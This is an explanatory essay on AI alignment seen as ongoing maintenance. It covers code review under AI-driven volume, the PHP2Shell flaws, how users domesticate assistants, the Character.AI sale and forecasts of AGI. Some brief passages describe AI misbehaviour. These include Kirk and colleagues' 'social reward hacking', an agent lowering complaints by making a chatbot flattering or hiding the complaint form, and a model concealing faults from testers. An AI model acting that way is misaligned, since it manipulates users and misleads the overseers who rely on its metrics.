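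The company's pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were now about 310. By the table's percentages, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. People could comment on only so many changes, and most of the extra ones got a silent approval or only an automated review.

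Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is reassuring, but a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem. If d is the share of changes with a serious fault and n is the chance that someone notices and undoes such a change, the share of reverts is roughly

r = d × n.

In a hypothetical case, 4% of changes were faulty before and people noticed half of them, so the revert share was 2%. If the faulty share doubled to 8% and people noticed only a quarter of the faults, the revert share would still be 2%. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that their measures can miss incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They also found that bug fixes per developer had grown faster than new features, but couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

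The benefit was also smaller in older code repositories, where maintenance tends to be harder. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Reviewers elsewhere are under similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organizations working on AI kept reviewing about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. But by June 2026 they wrote far fewer comments per thousand lines, 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes made with AI and 46% for the others. Much of the decline in attention therefore didn't show up in the review rate. In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without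 any explicit review.

AI code review creates some work of its own. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid. The study found no support for the claim that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes, though this may be because overloaded teams are the ones that turn to it.

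Raters and safety testers may face a harder version of this problem, because a developer can't remove the effect of one bad rating from a trained model without retraining it, whereas a programmer can undo a bad change in minutes.

### The flaws in PHP

In October 2026, website operators had to urgently patch PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, had been in it for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem since 2024.

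Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is truer of the attack method than of the underlying bug. People had already seen the bug and judged it harmless, and AI added evidence that it mattered.

The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began soon after the fixes appeared (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Many operators took their sites offline as a precaution on October 21, the day of the release (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Nine days after the release, Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. By December, Irei (2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*) was asking whether the response had been an overreaction. This is hard to answer because the record can look the same whether a repair prevented a disaster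 or was never needed.

Haste was reasonable because attackers can learn quickly from a fix. In July, the developers of WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, released an emergency patch, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later (UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*). A patch protects only servers whose owners install it, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

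Money also limits what maintainers can notice. In 2024, a security firm spent two months auditing PHP's code, but the budget covered only the most critical parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*. The budget was small for software that most of the web relies on, though a fuller audit might not have changed anyone's mind about these bugs.

### What repair depends on

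The process view holds that people have to keep remaking alignment. Maintenance makes this concrete, because we can identify the raters, testers and engineers who do the work and count their hours. But maintenance can keep a system aligned only if breakdowns are visible, an employer pays someone to notice them, and the repairs restore something worth keeping.

People notice when a copier jams, but ordinary users saw no sign of the PHP flaws for years. A language model's failures can look like success, as when a user gives a high rating to a false but flattering answer. A model that hid its faults from testers would be even harder to repair.

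Paying people to notice problems is hard to justify because the cost appears in every budget, while the benefit is mostly harm that doesn't happen. A company under pressure to release its next model can cut its testing team and see no difference for months.

Jackson warns that repair doesn't always serve good ends, citing the routines that kept the Nazi war machine going. In a milder case, managers at Xerox equated good service with following the manual, so one technician kept a clean copy for inspectors and a private sheet of tips for the actual work. Technicians like him kept customers loyal, but they also kept managers, who could have replaced the manuals, from seeing how bad they were. Staff who quietly correct a poor AI system's mistakes may likewise help keep it in use.

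A defender of the property view can accept nearly all of this. Brakes need servicing, but some cars leave the factory with better brakes, which need less of it. The evidence from maintenance supports the claim that good performance lasts only with upkeep, but it doesn't show that upkeep matters more than training. Upkeep also can't help if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to make repairs.

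### When AI does the repair

Gerson and Star's argument implies that a system needs continual adjustment, but not that a person must do it. Xerox's diagnostic system failed in 1991 because it covered only familiar faults. Current AI can help find unfamiliar ones, as in the PHP case, where it also helped defenders test their fixes. If attackers need only 90 minutes, a fix held for a day awaiting human approval may come too late. The case for automatic repair is strongest where delay is the main danger and a test can show whether the fix works.

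People may learn less from repairs that an AI does. Orr's technicians disliked "shotgunning", which meant swapping parts until a fault went away, because it didn't reveal the cause. A person who silently approves an AI's fix learns about as little, however well the AI understood the problem. An AI could write up each repair as a Eureka tip, with a problem, a cause and a solution, but people would need time to read the tips. Technicians at Xerox in Canada had to write and check their tips on top of their normal workload.

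Letting AI make repairs raises the question of who decides what counts as a fault. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce the number of complaints about its chatbot. The agent could correct the answers that mislead people, make the chatbot more flattering, or make the complaint form harder to find. Any of these might reduce complaints, and someone who looked only at the number of complaints couldn't tell which change the agent had made. Some researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at. A company that lets AI maintain its models could keep a similar record of repairs that no person has examined, and check those first when something goes wrong.

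## How users make conversational AI part of daily life

Users also do some of the work of fitting a technology into their routines and values, mostly unpaid and at home. This process, called domestication, changes the technology as well as the routines and values. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992) developed the idea for televisions, telephones and home computers in *Information and communication technologies and the moral economy of the household*. They borrowed the word from the taming of wild animals.

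Domestication researchers describe the household as a "moral economy". A family earns and spends money in the wider economy, but its own history and values influence what it buys and what its purchases mean. One family may treat the telephone as a teenager's link to friends, and another mainly as a bill to keep down. The household also consumes a television in two ways, as a piece of furniture and through the programs it shows.

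Silverstone and his coauthors distinguish four overlapping phases, which Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, briefly defines. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Phase | What people do | With a television in 1992 | With a conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Manage its entry into the home | Agree on a set and pay for it | Open a free account, often without asking anyone |
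| Objectification | Give it a physical and symbolic place | Stand it in the living room | Keep it on a phone and perhaps give it a name |
| Incorporation | Fit it into their routines | Watch the news after dinner | Ask for a recipe at six o'clock |
| Conversion | Use it to present themselves to others | Discuss last night's program at work | Recommend it to a friend, or hide that it wrote the letter |

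Silverstone and colleagues thought that households often changed the computers they brought home much more than the computers changed them. There is little public evidence for this. Their first project covered 20 families, but Haddon reports that the case studies were hard to make available and that many later commentators seem to know only one of them.

Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, followed the launch of CD-i, a Philips player for interactive discs. Philips at first favored educational software, and early market research suggested that buyers would be people who wanted to improve themselves. The actual buyers wanted other things, and Philips had to rethink its strategy. Of the four households in the study, two had abandoned the player or passed it on within six months. The researchers acknowledge that four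 households prove little, but Philips's change of plan shows that a large company could not decide by itself what its product was for.

### The user that designers have in mind

Steve Woolgar came to nearly the opposite view after 18 months inside a company that made microcomputers, mainly for schools. In *Configuring the user*, Woolgar (1991) argues that designers "configure" users by defining who they are and limiting what they are likely to do. The idea is close to Akrich's scripts, but Woolgar watched the designers at work.

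The company's staff knew users largely through stories. In one, a school had left its computer in the box for up to four months because everyone was too scared to unpack it. A technical support employee told Woolgar that the engineers typically "don't have a clue about users". Some on the engineering side saw little point in asking users what they wanted, because users knew only about existing products.

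Before launching a new computer, the company tested it on people standing in for ordinary customers. The computer had to be kept secret from real customers, so the testers recruited people who worked at the company, including Woolgar and two people from the night shift, and set it up in a terraced house near the factory. They asked one woman, Ruth, to connect a printer. She compared the instructions with the sockets for some time before saying that she must be "extremely thick". The testers then found that the task was impossible because they had given her a cable for an earlier model.

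Ruth was ready to blame herself until the company's staff blamed the equipment. The episode is good evidence that a company can influence who counts as a competent user, but it happened in a test with those staff in the room. Silverstone and Haddon object that Woolgar never establishes whether configuration works on people at home, and that his user is an isolated person at a keyboard, with no family or budget. One of Woolgar's own stories supports them. An employee who visited a school found that someone there had in effect rewritten the manual by pinning very simple instructions above the computers. The instructions were worn, as if people had taken them down and put them back many times.

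Mackay, Carne and colleagues, in *Reconfiguring the user*, studied a software development method that involves users throughout. They argued that designers build meanings into a product and users also interpret it. Users and the designers' own organization also configured the designers. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams, in *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to where researchers chose to look. Woolgar studied designers and Silverstone's group studied consumers, so each saw one part of a longer process. Hyysalo and colleagues recommend following a technology for years, through all the places where people change it.

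### A product that keeps changing

A company that runs a conversational assistant can observe much of how users make it part of daily life. The engineers Woolgar studied relied on stories from technical support, whereas an AI company can sort millions of conversations by topic and change the product in response. It can therefore continue usability testing indefinitely, with its real customers as the subjects.

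This makes the four phases somewhat harder to apply. Silverstone and his coauthors assumed that the household brings home a fairly stable object and works out what to do with it. Television was already a partial exception, since broadcasters changed the programs while the set stayed the same. An AI company can change the equivalents of both the set and the programs overnight. A teacher who has learned how to word a request for lesson plans may find that a new model responds differently to the same wording, and then has to domesticate the assistant again.

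The household also matters less. Parents could put the television where they could see what their children watched, but a conversation on a phone is easy to keep private. Even in the CD-i study, three of the four buyers wanted the player for themselves. Domestication researchers later looked beyond the home because of mobile phones, and personal AI assistants give them more reason to do so.

An assistant that remembers what users tell it is harder to leave. Someone who has spent a year telling it about their diet, job and family gets more useful answers, and would have to start again with a competitor. The user has adapted the product to their own life, but the results are stored on the company's servers.

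Unlike a television, the assistant also replies to its users. It can suggest another question, praise an idea or recommend itself for the next task, so its replies influence how large a part it plays in someone's day. Designers, who once had to build their assumptions about users into a device's case and manual, can now train a model to respond differently to each user.

### What people ask ChatGPT

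The largest study of how people use an assistant is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard. It covers consumer accounts from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Automated tools classified the conversations, and the researchers did not read any messages.

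In about 49% of messages, users asked ChatGPT for information or advice. In another 40%, they asked it to produce something, such as a draft or a plan, and the remaining 11% involved personal reflection, exploration or play. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

Chatterji and colleagues found that people kept sending more work messages to ChatGPT, but personal use grew faster, so the work share fell from 47% to 30%. With that drop in share, total use has to grow by only 57% for the number of work messages to stay the same.

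Companionship was a small part of this use. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play at 0.4%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still more than 47 million. The share of messages is also a poor guide to how many people are involved, since a few heavy users could have sent many of them.

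OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series of data releases called Signals. The first drew on 100,000 conversations (Axios, *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads*, 2026). By October 2026, practical advice was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while writing had dropped from 34% to 21% since July 2024 (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Work requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). The earlier study had already put work at about 30% in mid-2025, so either the two sources count differently or the decline has stopped. Some work may also have moved to company accounts, which neither source covers.

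OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* describes "more embedded use" and increasingly recurring tasks. That sounds like incorporation, but the figures can't show what the tasks replaced or what they mean to users. A request for a bedtime story might come from a parent who now reads to a child every night, or from one who has stopped making up stories. A researcher would have to visit the home, as Silverstone's group did, to tell which.

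Studies of companion apps cover a much smaller group in more detail. Pentina and colleagues found that attachment grows as people come to see the AI as humanlike and unique and talk to it more, until some feel they can't leave. Maples and colleagues found users who felt less lonely and had a sense of support that may have helped prevent suicide. Laestadius and colleagues found emotional dependence that resembled unhealthy relationships between people. The same app can probably support some users and make others dependent, or have both effects on one user at different times.

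### When the assistant influences what people want

Hannah Rose Kirk, who had also led the work on "alignment" as an empty signifier, draws on these studies in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) to argue that close relationships with AI create a new alignment problem. According to the paper, developers usually assume that a person has goals, train a system to serve those goals, and use the person's feedback to check whether it does. This works only if the goals are stable and the system doesn't change them.

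Suppose p stands for a user's preferences, a for how the assistant behaves, and U(a, p) for how well that behavior satisfies those preferences. If p is fixed, the developer can look for the behavior that makes U as large as possible. If the assistant's behavior changes the preferences, the developer is instead maximizing

U(a, p(a)),

and can increase it either by serving the user better or by making the user easier to please.

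Take a lonely person and two possible assistants, with invented ratings out of 10.

| Assistant | By the user's preferences at the start | By the user's preferences after a year with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to see friends | 8 | 8 |
| Flatters the user and is always available | 5 | 9 |

A developer who relies on ratings after a year will choose the flatterer. The user at the start would have chosen the other one.

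Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to influence a user's preferences and perceptions for short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training a model to win approval can make it flattering.

The user's original preferences aren't necessarily the right standard. People who take up running may hate the first month and later be glad that someone pushed them. The paper therefore draws on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and relationships with others. It asks how an assistant should weigh present wishes against future ones, help people choose without choosing for them, and offer company without replacing friends.

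Developers can check whether these needs are met, as well as how users rate the assistant. But someone still has to decide how much discomfort now is worth accepting for later growth, and a company that decides this for its users is overruling them for their own good. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure autonomy, and particularly to separate legitimate changes of mind from undue influence. Giving users more say over what the assistant should encourage would help, although the assistant may influence that choice too.

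It is uncertain how often any of this happens. Kirk and colleagues note that most people don't have close relationships with AI, and that much of the relevant research comes from single sessions. But even without a close relationship, an assistant that many people consult about food, money or their children could gradually change what they want.

A tendency to flatter is a property of a model that developers can test for and reduce before release. But they can't learn from an hour-long test what a year of conversations does to someone, so part of the evidence has to come from people already using the system. This is one of the better arguments for the process view of alignment.

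Users' attachment to a system can also make it harder to correct. Users of companion apps have reported heartbreak when a company changed its rules on sexual content, and grief when a service shut down. A developer who finds a serious fault in such a model may therefore have to withdraw it over its users' objections, even if the model itself does nothing to resist.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, claimed in 2024 to receive 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Kirk and colleagues cite this claim and an estimate that people spent four times as long with its characters as with ChatGPT. By the standards of domestication theory, these users had made the product their own.

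Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). The company might sell users' chats along with other assets, and 42 attorneys general objected, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026).

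In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of the company's former valuation. The sale still needs a court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company says the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

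People keep their televisions when the manufacturer goes bankrupt, but Character.AI's adult users could keep talking to their characters only because an outside buyer had acquired the service, and that buyer would also get their conversations. Public officials raised the objections that carried legal weight. It isn't clear how far those objections led to the exception for minors, but a user acting alone could hardly have obtained it. Users could delete their accounts, but they would lose a character they might have spent years with.

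People who run an open-weight model on their own computers are in a stronger position because, like the owner of a television, they can keep what they have. The model and the chats stay with them whatever happens to the developer, though they also have to manage without the developer's upkeep.

### How much users settle

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Together they strongly influence what an assistant is for. Users' shift from writing with it towards asking it for advice came from many separate decisions, much as CD-i's buyers decided they didn't want educational discs.

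OpenAI still has some influence over how people use ChatGPT, because it decides which tools they can choose from. IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese summary of an OpenAI report, notes that messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image tool in April.

OpenAI also decides how to respond to what its users do. Axios suggests that more personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. If advertising comes to depend on long conversations in which people reveal a lot about themselves, the company will have a financial reason to encourage the behavior that worries Kirk and colleagues. Users' habits would then influence the product in ways they hadn't asked for.

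Individual users decide how they use an assistant day to day, but they have little control over how the model behaves, because a few companies train the leading models. They can threaten to leave, but the threat weakens as the assistant accumulates memories of them. A right to take those memories to a competitor would give users more bargaining power, if the competitor's assistant could use them.

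## Shared visions of the future and expectations of artificial general intelligence

Users can only fit a technology into their lives after somebody has paid to build it. Investors and governments often pay years before anyone knows whether it will work, because of what they expect it to become. Some researchers in science and technology studies examine the visions of a good future that nations share. Others examine how particular promises attract money and commit people to keeping them. Both groups suggest that some possible versions of a technology disappear before there is a product to use or test.

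### Two nuclear futures

Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a collectively held and institutionally supported vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. They thought their field had paid too little attention to how people outside science promote technology, and so had no good account of how technology relates to political power. In 2015 Jasanoff added that people perform these visions in public, for example in a president's speech or a national budget, so one engineer's private vision does not qualify.

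People in both the United States and South Korea had long connected nuclear power with nationhood. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and needed "containment". The South Korean government instead promoted "atoms for development", importing the technology and making it part of the country's scientific and political life. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions led the two countries to respond very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after Three Mile Island, while South Korea kept building them.

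Costs explain some of this too. American orders had collapsed before the accident because reactors were getting more expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. South Korea had little fuel of its own and a fast-growing economy. The two countries differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the contrast came from the imaginary. The comparison is better evidence that the same accident can have different political meanings.

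A national vision also leaves people out. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* describes residents of Buan, a rural town in South Korea, who had little say in nuclear policy between 2003 and 2005, when the government wanted to put a waste repository there. Langdon Winner had made a similar complaint about histories that cover only the groups with a voice in a design.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

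The sociology of expectations deals with narrower claims, such as that a new drug will work within five years. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that such claims matter most before a technology has shown any practical value, when investors must keep funding something they can't yet judge. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, brought the early work together in a journal issue. Researchers in this field call expectations "performative", meaning that stating them also changes what others do.

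Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch researchers, described how promises turn into requirements. They studied membrane technology, the making of thin filters that separate substances, and followed how a label that scientists had used to win support became a field with its own programs and experts. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers or a company promise that a technology will do something valuable.
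2. Investors provide money and skilled people move in from other work, which makes the promise more believable.
3. Rivals respond, because they could lose a lot if the promise came true without them.
4. Sponsors write milestones into plans and contracts. People now ask whether the project is on schedule, and seldom whether the goal makes sense.
5. Anyone who misses a milestone has to explain why, and usually makes a new promise to keep the money coming.

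Rivals can take the third step without believing the promise. Suppose a company puts the chance that it will come true at 20%. Being left behind would cost the company $500 billion, and keeping up costs $60 billion. The expected loss from doing nothing is

0.2 × $500 billion = $100 billion,

so the company invests in something it thinks will probably fail. Other companies may then take its investment as a sign of confidence.

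Moore's law is the classic example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted this would continue. In 1975 he revised the period to two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around the prediction, and each had to keep up because it expected the others to. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie therefore described the law as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

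It was only partly self-fulfilling because belief can't remove physical limits. Suppose chips improve by g percent a year, and that

g = a + b·e,

where a is the improvement that would happen anyway, e is the improvement people expect, and b is how much each expected point adds through extra investment. If a is 10 and b is 0.5, then an industry that expects 20% gets 20%, and the prophecy comes true. An industry that expects 40% gets 30%. The promise has made chips better than they would have been, but investors are still disappointed.

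Researchers who study expectations of new technologies usually describe disappointment. The Expectations Network, which researchers set up in 2002, noted that early hype in fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology is often far out of proportion to the results. In clinical biotechnology, failed expectations severely damaged the reputations of some professions and companies.

### Three texts on the risks of AI

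*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the idea of imaginaries to AI risk. It compares one manifesto-like text from each of three groups on four dimensions. MIRI's *The Problem* represents people worried about extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of the harm AI does now.

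| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Humanity survives if it halts or strictly controls superintelligence | Growth and abundance without limit | Technology serves marginalized communities, who can also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Nearly everyone loses if a misaligned system gains power | Markets and builders lead, and regulators get in the way | Communities share decisions, and researchers pay them for taking part |
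| Role of science and technology | AI could take over research and outrun human understanding | Technology can solve any material problem | The effects depend on who uses it, and not building is sometimes best |
| Human agency | Governments have a narrow chance to act together | Entrepreneurs will succeed if left free | Grassroots action can change an unjust course |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find all three texts deterministic, because each presents a future as nearly certain unless people adopt the group's own remedy. This makes other policies look pointless. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer regulators to watch what AI systems do in practice and adjust the rules, which is close to the process view of alignment. They criticize the EU AI Act for sorting systems into risk categories in advance, because a system that looks harmless when it is classified may do harm in an unexpected setting.

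However, "deterministic" is a strange word for a warning. Someone who says a bridge will collapse unless engineers repair it believes that people can change what happens. MIRI could be wrong about how likely extinction is or which remedies would work, but settling those questions takes evidence that a comparison of texts can't provide. One text per group is also a small sample, and it leaves out, for example, people who see AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly.

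It is also unclear whether these are imaginaries in Jasanoff's sense, since human extinction is not a desirable future and a manifesto doesn't need institutional backing. An earlier, looser definition by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, fits the three texts better.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy. A 2023 US executive order, for instance, used a computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models needed attention. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. Officials may have chosen that threshold because computation is easy to measure, without having any particular vision of the future.

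### Three trillion dollars

The largest promise in technology today is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. The money that companies have committed fits van Lente and Rip's account well. Stanciuc (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. More than $1 trillion of this is Alphabet's, nearly eight times what it had committed a year earlier. A similar count in July, which left out Oracle, came to about $2.4 trillion.

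About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases, some of which run for 30 years. A lease turns a promise into a literal obligation, because the company owes the rent whether or not the technology arrives. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep telling customers and investors that the technology is coming. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, are now spending more cash than they take in. Gartner, a research firm, has warned that much of the investment may never pay off.

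Existing demand could explain a good part of this spending. People already pay a lot for AI, and a company that can't serve its current customers would want more data centers even if nobody had mentioned general intelligence. Some of the money isn't for data centers. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what the companies' boards expected when they signed the leases, and whether they would have signed them for today's products alone.

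### When the forecasts were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, also underestimated it. These results give people who study hype a reason not to assume that forecasts of general intelligence are sales talk.

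| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
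| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Company leaders were the main exception, and were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Forecasters also did well on the wider economy, where most had expected little effect on employment or output by now. The underestimates were mainly about test scores, mathematics and revenue.

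The website AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd, but it deliberately picks the most prominent claims and grades them against their deadlines. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. If a leader promises something in six months and delivers it in twelve, the site records a miss, even though Todd would consider the forecast roughly right.

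*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said they aimed for accuracy and were not making a recommendation, though they hoped to start a debate about how to steer AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd estimates 70 to 90% and still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

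A forecast can therefore be a performance and still be true. Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors believe them, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false. Someone who applied the lesson of stem cells and nanotechnology to AI in early 2025 would have been badly wrong about what AI could do by the end of 2026.

Leaders' forecasts may have come close because they were partly plans. The superforecasters' low expectations had little effect on progress, since superforecasters don't decide what Alphabet spends. The leaders' expectations did affect spending, and as with the chips in the example above, that spending may have produced most of the progress they had promised. Or the leaders may have known more about what was happening in their laboratories. Todd's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. In mathematics, though, belief can lead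 people to fund an attempt at a proof but can't make the proof valid.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the group's dates.

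Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

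Their main evidence came from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. The speed-up due to AI is then about

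1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

METR's estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the part due to AI would be only about 8%, and the revised forecasts would lose much of their support. METR also judged that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this, so outside readers can't check that judgment.

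*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance, describes a "certainty trough". The engineers who measured a missile's accuracy were fairly uncertain about it because they knew how many assumptions they had made. Opponents of the missile program were very uncertain. The people in between, who supported the program but didn't make the measurements, had the fewest doubts.

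METR's estimate lost some of its qualifications in a similar way. METR wrote "We guess" about the contribution of AI. Lifland and colleagues kept a range and the words "If they're right", but their title refers to an intelligence explosion in 2027. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) described the finding simply as a doubling. The certainty trough helps readers notice these lost qualifications, but it doesn't show that the people who sound sure are wrong. Company leaders often sound very sure, and Todd found that they weren't far off.

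Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important problems by trying known ideas with great persistence. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions, but replies that companies mostly want methods that work and don't need new theory for its own sake. This reply is persuasive for AI research where a quick experiment gives a clear answer, but less so where an experiment takes months or nobody agrees on how to measure success, as is often true of alignment.

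These two revisions came in the same week, but they are weaker evidence than two independent revisions would be. Both rely on METR's report, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of computers, and Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak.

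The disagreement over dates matters less for policy than it may seem, since few people would board a plane with a one-in-five chance of crashing. If Kokotajlo is right, there may be only a year or so to solve alignment before such a system exists. Those who rely on courts, regulators and professional habits to keep AI aligned would have no more time than that, and institutions usually change slowly.

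### Using an expectation to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies responded differently to the expectation that AI would soon do its own research. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

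Employees at the biggest AI companies signed a statement saying that society may need the option to buy time, and that nobody currently has the means to do so. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement less cautiously, as a call to slow down.

They also explained that they were asking a government because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In the earlier example, a company that stopped investing by itself would still face an expected loss of $100 billion. If all its rivals stopped too, nobody would get ahead and the loss would disappear. Companies therefore usually need an agreement to slow down, though each can speed up alone.

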